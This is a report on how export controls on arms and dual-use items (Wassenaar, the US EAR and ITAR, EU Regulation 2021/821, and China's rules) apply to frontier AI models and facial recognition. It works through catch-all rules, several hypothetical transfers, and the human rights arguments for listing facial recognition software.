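# Export controls on military technology and the gaps they leave for frontier AI and facial recognition

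## How transfers of military and dual-use technology are controlled

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. Governments use these laws to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, from hostile states, embargoed armies and forces likely to use them against civilians. The laws cover military items, which are arms and equipment made for armed forces, and dual-use items, such as machine tools, lasers and navigation units, which have both civilian and military uses.

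Export controls first applied to arms. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) traces their development in the United States. The government controlled only foreign military sales until the Second World War, then extended licensing to commercial products. It tightened the rules during the Cold War to stop the theft of US technology, and relaxed them afterwards as European, Japanese and later Chinese firms competed for the same buyers. As a result of this history, the rules still describe manufactured goods and the information needed to make them.

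### From treaty to national law

International agreements set the standards in this field, but only governments grant or refuse licences, each under its own law.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to assess arms exports before approving them. It covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, along with ammunition and parts. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says the treaty's criteria are meant to minimise the risk that transfers contribute to grave violations of human rights or of international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war. The treaty has no separate category for software or technical information. The United States, which signed the treaty but did not ratify it, and Russia, which never signed, are not members.

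Most of the technical detail in export controls comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 states that agrees control lists for conventional arms and related dual-use items. A control list is an official list of items, described by technical parameters, that need a licence. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), the munitions list has 22 entries, the last two of them for software and technology. The dual-use list has nine categories, including special materials, electronics, computers, sensors and aerospace. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta explain in SIPRI's *The Militarization of Technology* (2025) that an item belongs on the dual-use list if it is a major or key element in building up military capabilities.

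Wassenaar decisions have no legal force until governments write them into national law. Every member must agree to a change, which has become harder since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Wassenaar still issues a new edition of its control lists most years. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a trade-control bulletin from the University of Liège, records an edition on 5 December 2025, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2025) set its next plenary for Vienna in December 2026. Three related regimes keep similar lists for nuclear supplies, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

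In the United States, two departments license these exports. The State Department licenses weapons under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, using the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and their US Munitions List. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR and maintains their Commerce Control List. The Treasury Department adds sanctions, which, as Cremean notes, focus on the parties to a transaction.

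Under the text in force in August 2026, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item inside the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some items that foreign firms make abroad. A foreign product usually comes under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations. The foreign direct product rules can also bring a product under the EAR if its maker used certain US technology or software to produce it. Exporters do not need a licence for every covered item. Covered items that are not on the Commerce Control List are labelled EAR99, and most of them are exported without a licence.

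In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 governs dual-use items for all member states, while national governments control arms exports. National authorities also issue dual-use licences, but they work from one list, Annex I of the regulation. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) merges the lists of Wassenaar and the three sister regimes with the controls of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because merging takes time, the EU list lags behind Wassenaar's. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the version in force since November 2025 incorporated the Wassenaar lists of December 2024. Wassenaar published its next edition three weeks after that version took effect. Bromley and Maletta report that the November EU update was also the first to go beyond the regimes, adding quantum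 computers, additive manufacturing tools and some semiconductor technologies that all member states wanted to control.

China has two export control regimes. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items and works much as Western systems do, with lists, licences and checks on end users. A separate catalogue, based on China's foreign trade law, lists technologies that firms may not export and others that they may export only with a licence. The catalogue serves economic as well as military aims. For example, a revision in August 2020 added a technology for recommending content to individual users, as social media feeds do, that would not appear on any arms control list.

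### One export from start to finish

A company in the United States might sell a filament winding machine, which wraps fibre round a form to make hollow shapes that are light and very strong. Makers of gas cylinders and makers of rocket motor cases both buy these machines. The sale would include the machine, the program that controls it, a set of drawings and a week of training for the buyer's engineers.

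An exporter first classifies the item. If the US Munitions List does not describe a fibre-winding machine, for example, the exporter turns to the Commerce Control List, which closely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement here. The Wassenaar entry covers winding machines specially designed for making composite structures if their movements for positioning, wrapping and winding the fibre are coordinated and programmed in three or more axes. A machine with two such axes falls outside that entry, though another entry may still cover it. An exporter in doubt can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a classification, or ask the State Department whether the item counts as a weapon.

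Whether an item needs a licence also depends on its destination. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology, regional stability or crime control. The exporter checks these reasons against a chart of countries, and the same machine may need a licence for one country but not for its neighbour. Licence exceptions remove the requirement for some sales that would otherwise need a licence.

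The exporter then considers who will use the machine and for what. The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies to which exports require a licence, sometimes even for items that could otherwise be exported without one. An item that appears on no list may also need a licence because of its user or intended use, under what is called a catch-all control. According to Brockmann, these controls share a common core, which covers end uses in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. If no list covered the two-axis machine and its buyer ran a missile programme, a catch-all control would be the only rule requiring a licence.

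"Military end use" is narrower than it sounds. Each legal system has its own definition, and the one that Wassenaar states agreed in 2003, which Bromley and Maletta reproduce, is use in conjunction with an item on the national military list. An army's payroll software would not obviously qualify. Under the same 2003 text, the licence requirement applies when the authorities of the exporting country inform the exporter that the item is or may be meant for such a use, so a catch-all control written this way depends on the authorities knowing about the sale.

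If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS and describes the item, the buyer and the intended use. Other departments join the review. In its published definitions, BIS mentions two committees chaired by the State Department, one for nuclear-related applications and another, called the Shield, for those related to chemical and biological weapons. BIS may approve the application, refuse it, or return it without action, for instance because papers are missing or a licence exception already covers the sale.

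An approval often comes with conditions, which may tie the machine to one site or purpose, forbid resale, or require the exporter to report on delivery. The licence covers only the deal it describes, and any unauthorised departure from it is a violation, apart from minor changes that the EAR permit. Because the machine is of US origin, the parties must go through the same checks again if it is later sold from the buyer's country to a third country.

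BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a specified item or transaction. It can do this without waiting for an application or a new list entry. For foreign-made items under the direct product rules, an official may give the notice orally if a signed version follows within two working days. Exporters who receive no notice must still follow the other rules.

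### Goods, software and technology

The machine, the program and the drawings are examples of the three kinds of item on the lists: goods, software and technology. Goods are physical objects. Software, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022), means one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Technology means "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product", which is much narrower than its everyday meaning. The drawings for a drone's wing are technology, but the drone itself is not. The information can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, models and manuals, or technical assistance, such as instruction, skills and consulting. The week of training counts as part of the export because it is technical assistance.

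The munitions list specifically covers software for military offensive cyber operations, for determining the effects of weapons, and for military command and communications. It also covers software specially designed or modified to let ordinary equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. Most other software needs a licence if it was specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using a listed item.

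"Specially designed" is thus the test for whether software or a component was made for a controlled item or function. Much depends on its meaning, but Wassenaar does not define it. The Wassenaar lists put defined terms in quotation marks and give all other words their dictionary meaning, and this phrase appears without quotation marks. Brockmann observes that some states interpret it strictly and others leniently.

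US law defines "specially designed" in two steps. The text that BIS publishes first covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance or function, and any part, accessory or piece of software for use in or with a listed item. A series of releases then excludes many parts and programs. One release applies to anything developed as a general-purpose product, with no knowledge that it would be used for a particular commodity or type of commodity. Documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts, must establish this.

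The regulation uses a garage door opener to illustrate the first step. Equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically needs a licence. An opener also sends an electrical signal that triggers something at a distance, but its range is short and its encoding simple, so it lacks the properties that define a detonator control. Someone could misuse an opener to set off a bomb, but that would not make it specially designed for that purpose, because the test depends on how the product was developed.

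The test for technology is whether it is "required", which covers only the information needed to reach the controlled performance of a listed item. In BIS's example, a product is controlled if it operates at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together yield a product that reaches 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises it to at least 400 MHz. Only D and E are required technology, even though the controlled product cannot be built without A, B and C. Required technology keeps that status even when someone uses it for an unlisted product. The US text applies the same test to software.

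These controls have wide exemptions. The general notes to the Wassenaar Arrangement dual-use list exempt technology that is already in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. "In the public domain" means available without restrictions on further dissemination other than copyright. Basic scientific research is work done mainly to understand phenomena, without a specific practical aim. Software is exempt if it is in the public domain, or if shops sell it from stock without restriction and users can install it without much help from the supplier. The notes also exempt the minimum technology needed to install, run and repair an item whose export a government has already authorised, so the winding machine's operating manual can be exported under the machine's own licence.

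The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude most published information and fundamental research. Posting a program or paper on a public website counts as publication. Research qualifies if scientists in the field ordinarily publish such results and the researchers have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. A result loses this exclusion if a company or university decides to withhold it. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR even after publication, as do files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to produce a firearm.

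### Transfers without a shipment

An intangible transfer is the sending of software or technology electronically or by instruction, with no physical shipment. A customs officer can inspect a winding machine at a port or airport, but the machine's program and drawings can leave by email. Wassenaar Arrangement members agreed long ago that national law should allow controls on listed software and technology however they are transferred, and their statement on the subject names electronic media, fax and telephone as the minimum. SIPRI warned in 2018 that intangible transfers are difficult to detect and monitor, and Brockmann adds that enforcement has to rely on special methods, such as audits that use digital forensics.

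US law goes further by treating some disclosures within the country as exports. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which it calls a deemed export. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance for staff at an American physics laboratory that employs many foreign scientists, explains that the law treats this as an export to the person's country of citizenship. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation can be a release, and so can letting someone inspect equipment closely enough to learn the technology from it.

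The deemed export rule can apply to source code, which programmers write and read, but not to object code, which computers run and people can learn little from directly. Showing source code to a foreign colleague in California may therefore be a deemed export, while giving the same colleague a copy of the object code is not. Sending either one abroad is an ordinary export.

Cloud computing makes it even less clear what counts as a transfer, because a customer abroad can use a program that never leaves the supplier's servers. States disagree about which act needs a licence. Bromley and Maletta list uploading the software, giving access to it and downloading it as possibilities.

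### Frontier models and facial recognition in outline

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Its makers set goals for it, gather and prepare the texts, images and other examples that serve as training data, choose an algorithm by which the model learns from them, and then train it. Researchers share the basic algorithms openly. Training produces the weights, which are the numbers the model learns. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the working model. Anyone who has both, and enough computing power, can run, copy or adapt the model.

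Some developers publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. The customer sends a request, and the developer's computers run the model and return only the answer. The customer never holds the model, though a competitor can still extract some of its ability by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lawyers had debated for years whether such remote access could be an export, and the question became pressing in June 2026, when the US government issued an export order on two models from the American developer Anthropic.

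The older definitions can be interpreted in different ways when applied to any of these pieces. Brockmann finds that a model, or the data and algorithms behind it, might be controlled as software or as technology, and that many states are unsure which approach to take.

Facial recognition software compares faces in images to verify a claimed identity or identify an unknown person. It builds on facial detection, which only detects whether an image contains a face. Verification compares one face with one record, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares an unknown face with many records, as when police check live footage of a crowd against a list of suspects. Bromley and Maletta note that verification is usually more accurate because the person knows about the camera and cooperates. Identification often relies on footage shot at a distance, and a false match can send police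 or soldiers after the wrong person. Modern systems learn from large sets of labelled photographs, so they too consist of code and trained weights.

### Why armed forces now buy from civilian firms

For much of the twentieth century, new technology tended to move from defence to civilian use, which economists call spin-off. Bromley and Maletta report a broad consensus that the direction has changed since the 1990s. Defence research budgets fell after the Cold War, civilian companies became the larger source of research money and new ideas, and arms makers started to build commercial cloud computing, semiconductors and AI into their own systems.

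Governments have encouraged closer ties between civilian and defence technology. In a 1994 memorandum, US defence secretary William Perry sought to lower the barriers between the two sectors. China adopted "military-civil fusion" as a national strategy in 2014. The European Defence Fund now invites proposals for projects that bring civilian inventions into defence. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European research funders have also been dropping old rules that separated civilian and defence research. In July 2025, the European Commission proposed opening Horizon Europe, its main civilian research programme, to dual-use projects from 2028.

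Facial recognition followed this path almost exactly. The US government funded much of the early work for policing and security. From the 2000s, the main advances came from civilian companies, which sold the software for phones, banks and shops, and armed forces then returned as customers. According to press reports cited by Bromley and Maletta, the US Army signed a contract in 2023 with the software company RealNetworks to adapt its SAFR facial recognition program for a small autonomous drone, for use in special operations that include target acquisition.

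Sometimes militaries can use a civilian product without modifying it. Cremean recalls that SpaceX sent 5,000 terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service to Ukraine at the start of the war in 2022, and that they ended up being used in combat.

This strains a system built around arms makers. A missile manufacturer sells to a few governments, knows which listed item each of its components serves, and employs full-time licensing staff. A software company may have thousands of customers in dozens of countries and a product designed for none of them in particular. Brockmann suspects that some companies and researchers do not realise they are exporters. Tighter lists would not easily solve this, because the breadth of use that makes a civilian product attractive to an army also makes it costly to control. Bromley and Maletta point out that Wassenaar's own guidelines keep general commercial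 materials and components off the dual-use list, and that its members hesitate to list anything in wide civilian use for fear of disrupting ordinary trade.

Export control lists cover software and information mainly through their tie to a particular listed item. This leaves a gap for frontier AI, because a general-purpose model has no such tie and foreign users can use it without ever receiving a copy. No Wassenaar entry names facial recognition, so companies can usually export a product designed for shops and banks to a foreign army or police force without a licence, unless a catch-all control or a national rule applies.

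## The case for relying on existing lists and catch-all rules

Some export control specialists think this gap is smaller than it looks. They argue that existing tests cover software made for weapons, and that catch-all controls cover ordinary products bound for dangerous users. They therefore expect new list entries for AI models or facial recognition to add little security, while imposing licence requirements on sales to the banks, airports and universities that use the same products.

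US policy is now close to this position. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set computing thresholds for frontier models, but the government never enforced it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips, formally rescinded it in November 2026. That left the older rules to govern the models themselves.

### The security argument and the trade argument

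The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the security argument in about 2023, when GPT-4 had set off a debate about controlling language models. CSET observed that people were mostly discussing lists of items and banned customers, and neglecting the end-use catch-alls. The US government created these rules in the early 1990s for products that are widely available but useful to someone building a missile. They require a licence for any US-origin commodity, software or technology, and for some foreign ones, if the exporter knows it will help someone develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Since an AI model is software or technology, the rules apply to it without a new list entry.

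CSET gives the hypothetical example of a foreign company that has an American AI model and plans to transfer it to another foreign company. The model isn't on any control list, but if BIS believes the recipient might use it to develop a missile, it can tell the first company that the transfer now needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

Another set of US rules applies to people instead of items, forbidding "US persons" to support such weapons programmes anywhere in the world without a licence. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the country. Support includes making a shipment easier or performing a service that helps the programme. CSET argues that because the rule restricts what a person does, it applies even when the software is foreign, published or open source. It also avoids the constitutional objection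 that licensing the publication of code would restrain speech in advance. An American who uses a freely downloaded model to help design a biological weapon abroad breaks the law, whatever the model's legal status. The State Department's ITAR similarly forbid Americans to help a foreign person develop or use a weapon on the US Munitions List without authorisation.

The US government has already extended these powers to new technology. In October 2022, BIS used its authority over activities that "could involve" weapons of mass destruction to restrict US persons' support for advanced chip production in China. In December 2022, Congress allowed BIS to control US persons' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service"; the statute had previously mentioned only military intelligence. CSET suggested using this authority where officials cannot define a clear technical threshold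 for an AI system. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed wider military rules and a new category of "military-support end users", but the narrower military end-use rule was still in force in August 2026.

CSET does not claim that the rules cover everything. They do not apply to foreigners abroad who use foreign-made items that are outside US jurisdiction, or to work done entirely inside the United States without foreign persons. They also do not apply if an AI system's developers do not know, and BIS has not told them, that it could support a weapon of mass destruction. Most of CSET's examples concern such weapons, for which the catch-all rules are broadest. The rules for conventional military uses are much narrower.

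The trade argument is that new controls would burden ordinary business and research. The ENFORCE Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have let BIS license exports of AI systems. Its definition included systems that someone "could foreseeably" modify to perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. Cremean argues that this wording could cover face recognition in airports, shops and banks, because armies can use the same technique to track people in a conflict zone. Licensing would delay early research as well as finished products. Universities would need deemed export licences for many foreign students. Of the doctorates that international students earned in the United States in 2021, 83 per cent were in science and engineering.

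Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, argues that sweeping controls would also harm security. In *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, Hoefer (2025) predicts that they would lead other countries to build AI beyond American influence and push companies to move research abroad. The US government would then know less about where models go.

Neither Cremean nor Hoefer defends the rules as they stand. Cremean thinks BIS lacks a clear legal framework for exports of AI systems and would accept limits on core models or on specific uses such as targeting. Hoefer calls the Entity List "ill-equipped" for AI and wants to rank models by risk and intended use. Both predict costs without measuring them. Their arguments support drafting any new entry narrowly more than they support having none.

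The Wassenaar Arrangement's own criteria also favour caution. Under its *Best Practice Documents* (2018), members should consider whether an item is available outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already controls it. The Arrangement's *Control Lists* still include these criteria alongside the lists of December 2025. Open-weight models do badly on the first two, because anyone can copy them and China, a major producer of AI, is not a member. General-purpose models are also hard to specify clearly, because no single number measures their military value the way megahertz measure a chip's speed.

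Opponents of new entries also cite a Wassenaar note that "general commercially applied materials or components should not be included". In the published documents, this note belongs to the criteria for the Sensitive List, a smaller group of items that members treat more strictly, although Bromley and Maletta present it as a guideline for the whole dual-use list. The criteria for the ordinary dual-use list contain no such exclusion, so members could add a commercial product without breaking their own guidelines.

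### Algorithms, training data and trained models

How much the lists already cover depends on how the "required" and "specially designed" tests apply to the parts of an AI system. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann suggests checking each stage of the system's development for signs that its makers were working towards a controlled item.

A general machine-learning algorithm usually fails the "required" test. A standard method for training neural networks resembles production methods A, B and C in BIS's 400 MHz example, which were necessary but not enough. A missile maker may need the method, but so do companies that sort photographs or translate text, and the method alone does not give a missile any controlled function. Brockmann concludes that such algorithms would mostly fail the test even if the finished model were controlled. Most are also public, which would exempt them anyway.

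Training data can pass the test because people shape it for a purpose. Raw data is of little use by itself, so developers select from it, label it, cut it down and add to it. Brockmann sees a growing degree of intention in each of these steps.

Suppose an arms manufacturer wants a missile to recognise tanks. It gathers thermal images of armoured vehicles seen from above, labels each vehicle by type, removes the unclear images and adds versions with smoke and camouflage. The finished set is made to give a listed weapon one of its functions, and a foreign laboratory that received it could skip much of this work. An exporter would therefore have good reason to treat it as required technology. A set of street photographs labelled "car", "person" and "dog" would not qualify, even if the same manufacturer had used it for early training. Some models learn from huge collections of unlabelled data,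 and officials have less evidence for deciding whether those collections qualify.

The way arms companies obtain training data makes it easier to classify. According to Brockmann, many of them collect and label their own, or pay someone to build a data set that only they will use. The contracts and labelling instructions can then show what the data was for.

A trained model's weights reflect all these choices. Officials could apply either the technology test or the software test. The tank-recognition model would meet the software test because it is built into the missile's program. A general-purpose chatbot would not, because its makers designed it for no particular equipment. If an army later retrained the chatbot to guide the missile, the retrained version could be controlled while the original remained uncontrolled. Under the US definition, the developer's records from the time of development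 would support leaving the original uncontrolled, since they would show that it was made for customers of every kind.

Both tests depend on purpose, but a general model can be dangerous without having a military purpose. A frontier model might plan an attack or analyse intelligence better than a specially built one and still be on no list. Brockmann accepts that off-the-shelf products can end up in sensitive military systems, but he thinks that controlling every widely applicable model and data set would seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary trade. He recommends that governments explain how they interpret the two tests and consider adding specific sensitive technologies, including facial recognition, to the lists. His analysis therefore supports the claim that existing lists cover custom-made military AI, but not that they are enough.

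### The catch-all rules now in force

For everything else, the case depends on the catch-alls. Two US rules from BIS deal with military customers: 744.21 (*Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*) and 744.22, which restricts exports and other transfers that serve foreign military intelligence. The table lists them with the other main catch-alls and the Entity List.

| Rule | Items | Destinations or users | Trigger |
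|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons of mass destruction rules (744.2 to 744.4) | Any item under the EAR | Most countries | Exporter's knowledge, or notice from BIS |
| US military end-use rule (744.21) | A limited list | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Exporter's knowledge, or notice from BIS |
| The same rule (744.21) | Any item under the EAR | Belarus, Russia | Exporter's knowledge, or notice from BIS |
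| US military-intelligence rule (744.22) | Any item under the EAR | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and states such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea | Exporter's knowledge, or notice from BIS |
| US Entity List | Set for each entry, often every item under the EAR | Named bodies | A listed body takes part in the deal |
| EU Regulation 2021/821, Article 4 | Unlisted dual-use items | Weapons of mass destruction anywhere; military end use in states under an arms embargo | Notice from a national authority; exporters who are aware must report |
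| Wassenaar understanding of 2003 | Unlisted dual-use items | Military end use in states under a UN or applicable regional arms embargo | Notice from a national authority; exporters who are aware must report |

Rule 744.21 defines its terms broadly. Military end use includes building an item into a weapon and anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair, development or production of military items. Military end users include the armed forces, the national guard, the national police, most government intelligence agencies and any company whose activities are meant to support military end uses. BIS presumes it will refuse licences for the five countries with a limited item list. For Russia and Belarus, its policy is to refuse them, except for basic food and medicine.

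The item list greatly reduces the effect of these definitions. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, which reproduces the list as amended in August 2026, covers items ranging from depleted uranium and hydraulic fluid to cameras, lasers and aircraft. It includes information security software and some drone software, but has no entry for AI models or facial recognition. One entry mentions software for "the automatic generation of source codes", which frontier models can produce, but it appears to be limited to software specially designed for real-time processing equipment, which would leave out a general-purpose model. An American company that knowingly sold such a model to the Chinese army would therefore not need a licence under the rule's general prohibition, unless a feature such as encryption brought the product under another entry.

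In August 2026, for example, BIS lifted its national security controls on drones that can fly for less than three hours, along with the related software and technology. It kept these drones under the military end-use rule, so civilian buyers could get them more easily while military buyers in the named countries still needed a licence. The government could treat AI models the same way, but it would have to add them to the item list first.

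Rule 744.22 has no item list, so it covers any model or facial recognition system that is subject to the EAR. The US government relied on it in the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models. The rule applies only to customers that are intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces or national guard. It names some of them, such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. An army laboratory that designs tanks would usually come under rule 744.21 instead.

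The Entity List can cover bodies that neither rule mentions. The regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces allows the listing of anyone acting, or at significant risk of acting, against US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote but can remove them only unanimously, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The same committee keeps a separate Military End-User List. Inclusion on that list triggers a licence requirement only for the limited set of items under rule 744.21, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744*. Exporters must also watch for unlisted military customers in the named countries.

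Companies can escape a listing by trading through a subsidiary. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes a September 2025 rule that also applied the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. BIS suspended it that November as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a listing does not automatically cover a separate subsidiary.

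The European rule, Article 4, can apply to any unlisted dual-use item, but its military branch applies only if the purchasing or destination country is under an arms embargo. It defines military end use mainly as building items into listed military equipment, or using test and production equipment to make such equipment. A separate EU catch-all covers cyber-surveillance items.

The Wassenaar Arrangement understanding follows a similar pattern and relies on embargoes. Russia and China can veto any UN arms embargo against themselves, so only a regional embargo can bring either country within the understanding. The EU has a binding embargo on Russia, but its measure on China is a 1989 political declaration that member states interpret differently. Wassenaar members may adopt stricter national rules, as the United States has done.

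### Four transfers under the rules

The rules give different answers in four hypothetical cases. The exporters are companies in the United States or the EU.

In the first case, a company that sells face-matching software to shops rewrites it so that a military drone can identify a person from the air. Global Affairs Canada's guide to the national munitions list, which is much like Wassenaar's, includes drones "specially designed or modified for military use". The EU's 2009 *List of Defence-Related Products* covers software specially designed or modified for such equipment. The rewritten program meets this test, so the company needs authorisation whoever the buyer is, even without the catch-all rules.

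The version for shops is not on the list. If an army installed it on the drone without changes, the software would still not meet the test for listing, although the drone itself would be controlled. A small change, such as a new camera connection, is harder to classify, and states could reach different answers. Software for a civilian drone could still be controlled, because the list also covers software made to give ordinary equipment the same military functions.

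In the second case, a company sells a crowd-scanning package to the police of a state under no embargo. The package was not designed for a weapon, and no list entry covers it. The military branch of Article 4 and the Wassenaar understanding do not apply, because there is no embargo and ordinary policing is not a military end use. US law counts national police as military end users only in the seven countries covered by rule 744.21. Elsewhere, these rules require no licence unless the police force is on the Entity List, though the EU's cyber-surveillance rule might still apply to a European seller.

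The result varies even among the seven countries. In Russia or Belarus, the US rule covers every item subject to the EAR, so a seller who knows the customer is the national police needs a licence. In China, the police are military end users too, but the rule covers only a limited list of items. The package is not on that list, so the seller needs no licence unless another rule or a notice from BIS applies.

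Supporters of the present rules can defend this outcome on the grounds that the catch-alls exist to keep useful products away from weapons and hostile armed forces, and the package may be identical to one that an airport uses. That defence works only if "dangerous" means militarily dangerous. A government that also wants to prevent the police from tracking protesters would need a different rule.

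In the third case, an army laboratory in an embargoed state downloads an open-weight model. The rules should be strongest for Russia, since the EU has an arms embargo on it and rule 744.21 covers any item subject to the EAR. But published software is generally not subject to the EAR, so the US rule does not apply to the download. Article 4 would apply only if an authority had told the developer, or the developer was aware, that the laboratory wanted the model for a military end use. A developer who posts a model on a public website usually hasn't been told and isn't aware.

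This has happened, though with China. Cremean cites a Reuters report that research institutions linked to the Chinese military used Meta's publicly available Llama model to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Neither the control lists nor rule 744.21 would have required Meta to get a licence for such a download.

An American who helped the laboratory adapt the model could still break the law. BIS summarises the US-person rule as a ban on certain support for weapons of mass destruction and for military-intelligence end uses and users. The rule would cover a consultant who knowingly worked for a GRU laboratory, even though the model was free. The same help to a laboratory working on ordinary tanks would fall outside the rule, but the ITAR could cover it because tanks are on the US Munitions List.

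In the fourth case, the same laboratory uses a closed American model over the internet. Lawyers dispute whether this remote access is an export. If it is, rule 744.21 covers the Russian laboratory, provided the developer knows who is using the account. The same rule would not cover a Chinese laboratory with no intelligence role, because AI models are not on the rule's item list. Rule 744.22 would cover a Chinese military-intelligence laboratory.

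Even if remote access is not an export, the US-person rule still matters because it covers services. An American developer that knowingly ran its model for the GRU or for a missile programme could be supporting a prohibited user or end use without exporting anything. The rule alone would not bar work for an ordinary army laboratory. The closed-model case therefore depends on the country, the customer's role and the unsettled question of whether remote access is an export, even though the Russian and Chinese laboratories might ask the model to do the same work.

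### What exporters know and what officials can tell them

Critics object that catch-all rules work only if someone knows about the dangerous use. The exporter has to find out what the customer intends, and a military buyer can buy through a trading company or give a false purpose.

US law makes it harder for exporters to plead ignorance. CSET explains that "knowledge" includes being aware that a prohibited use is highly likely, and that a company that deliberately avoids the facts counts as having known them. BIS also expects exporters to look for "red flags", or unusual circumstances in a deal, and to resolve them before going ahead.

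Warning signs devised for manufactured goods may be less useful for AI. For example, one of the Wassenaar Arrangement's advisory questions for industry is whether a product is technically superior to those of established competitors. A machine-tool maker that answers yes has reason to look more closely at an order. But every frontier AI developer would hope to answer yes, and the answer would be the same for all its customers, so it would not help the developer decide which ones to examine. A developer that sells access to millions of people also cannot question each of them the way a machine-tool maker might question a foreign factory.

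Supporters of catch-all rules usually reply that governments can tell exporters about risks the exporters don't know of. Under rule 744.21, BIS can issue a notice covering "any item" if there is an unacceptable risk of military use in the seven countries. BIS could require a licence for an AI model going to the Chinese army without first adding models to the item list. It can notify one company or publish a requirement for everyone. European authorities can also inform an exporter under Article 4, but for conventional military uses they can do so only where there is an arms embargo.

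This works well for closed models, because only a few companies offer the most capable ones, and they can check, restrict or close customer accounts. An official who learns that a military laboratory is using a particular account can tell the developer the same day. Facial recognition is harder to control this way because many companies sell it, and resellers may stand between the maker and the police force or army. A notice to one supplier does not bind its competitors unless they receive it too or BIS makes the requirement public.

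For an open-weight model, officials would have to give the notice before publication, when they would seldom know which laboratory was going to download it. After publication, the developer could not refuse the model to a particular user.

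## The case for listing facial recognition as a controlled item

American and European companies can sell crowd-scanning software to most of the world's police forces without a licence. Human rights groups and some export control specialists therefore want facial recognition for mass surveillance to have its own entry on export control lists. Exporters would then need a licence to sell to any buyer in the countries covered, including resellers, even if they knew nothing about the buyer's plans.

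In 2016 the European Commission proposed bringing biometrics, the measurement of bodily features to identify people, under EU export controls, but the EU dropped the idea. In July 2024 BIS proposed adding facial recognition to the Commerce Control List. It appears never to have adopted the proposal.

### The human rights and military arguments

Ten organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, supported the BIS proposal in a joint comment published by Human Rights Watch (2024). The comment describes how police in Russia detained Yulia Zhivtsova, a 34-year-old English teacher, on a metro platform. They scanned her face and matched it to a picture taken at an anti-war protest a month earlier. Another protest was taking place that day, and the police held her for several hours to make sure she didn't attend, although she had no plans to. In Uganda, the government used facial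 recognition to find and arrest people alleged to have protested against the arrest of an opposition presidential candidate. In China, the authorities use it to identify and profile Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

The argument for control rests on scale, since police arrested protesters long before they had this software. BIS wrote in its proposal, *Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2024), that tracking people by their faces once took thousands of hours of manual work and was difficult or impossible on a large scale. Once software can do this work, police can check everyone who enters a station, and people who expect to be identified may stay away from protests.

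The ten groups also object that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour. This is a reason to regulate its use everywhere, including in the United States, but the objection would weaken if the software became more accurate. It also doesn't apply to Zhivtsova's case, where the match was correct.

The comment does not name an American supplier in any of its facial recognition cases. The only company the groups connect with the profiling of Uyghurs is SenseTime, which is Chinese. The cases are good evidence of what police can do with the software, but they do not show that a US licence requirement would have prevented its use.

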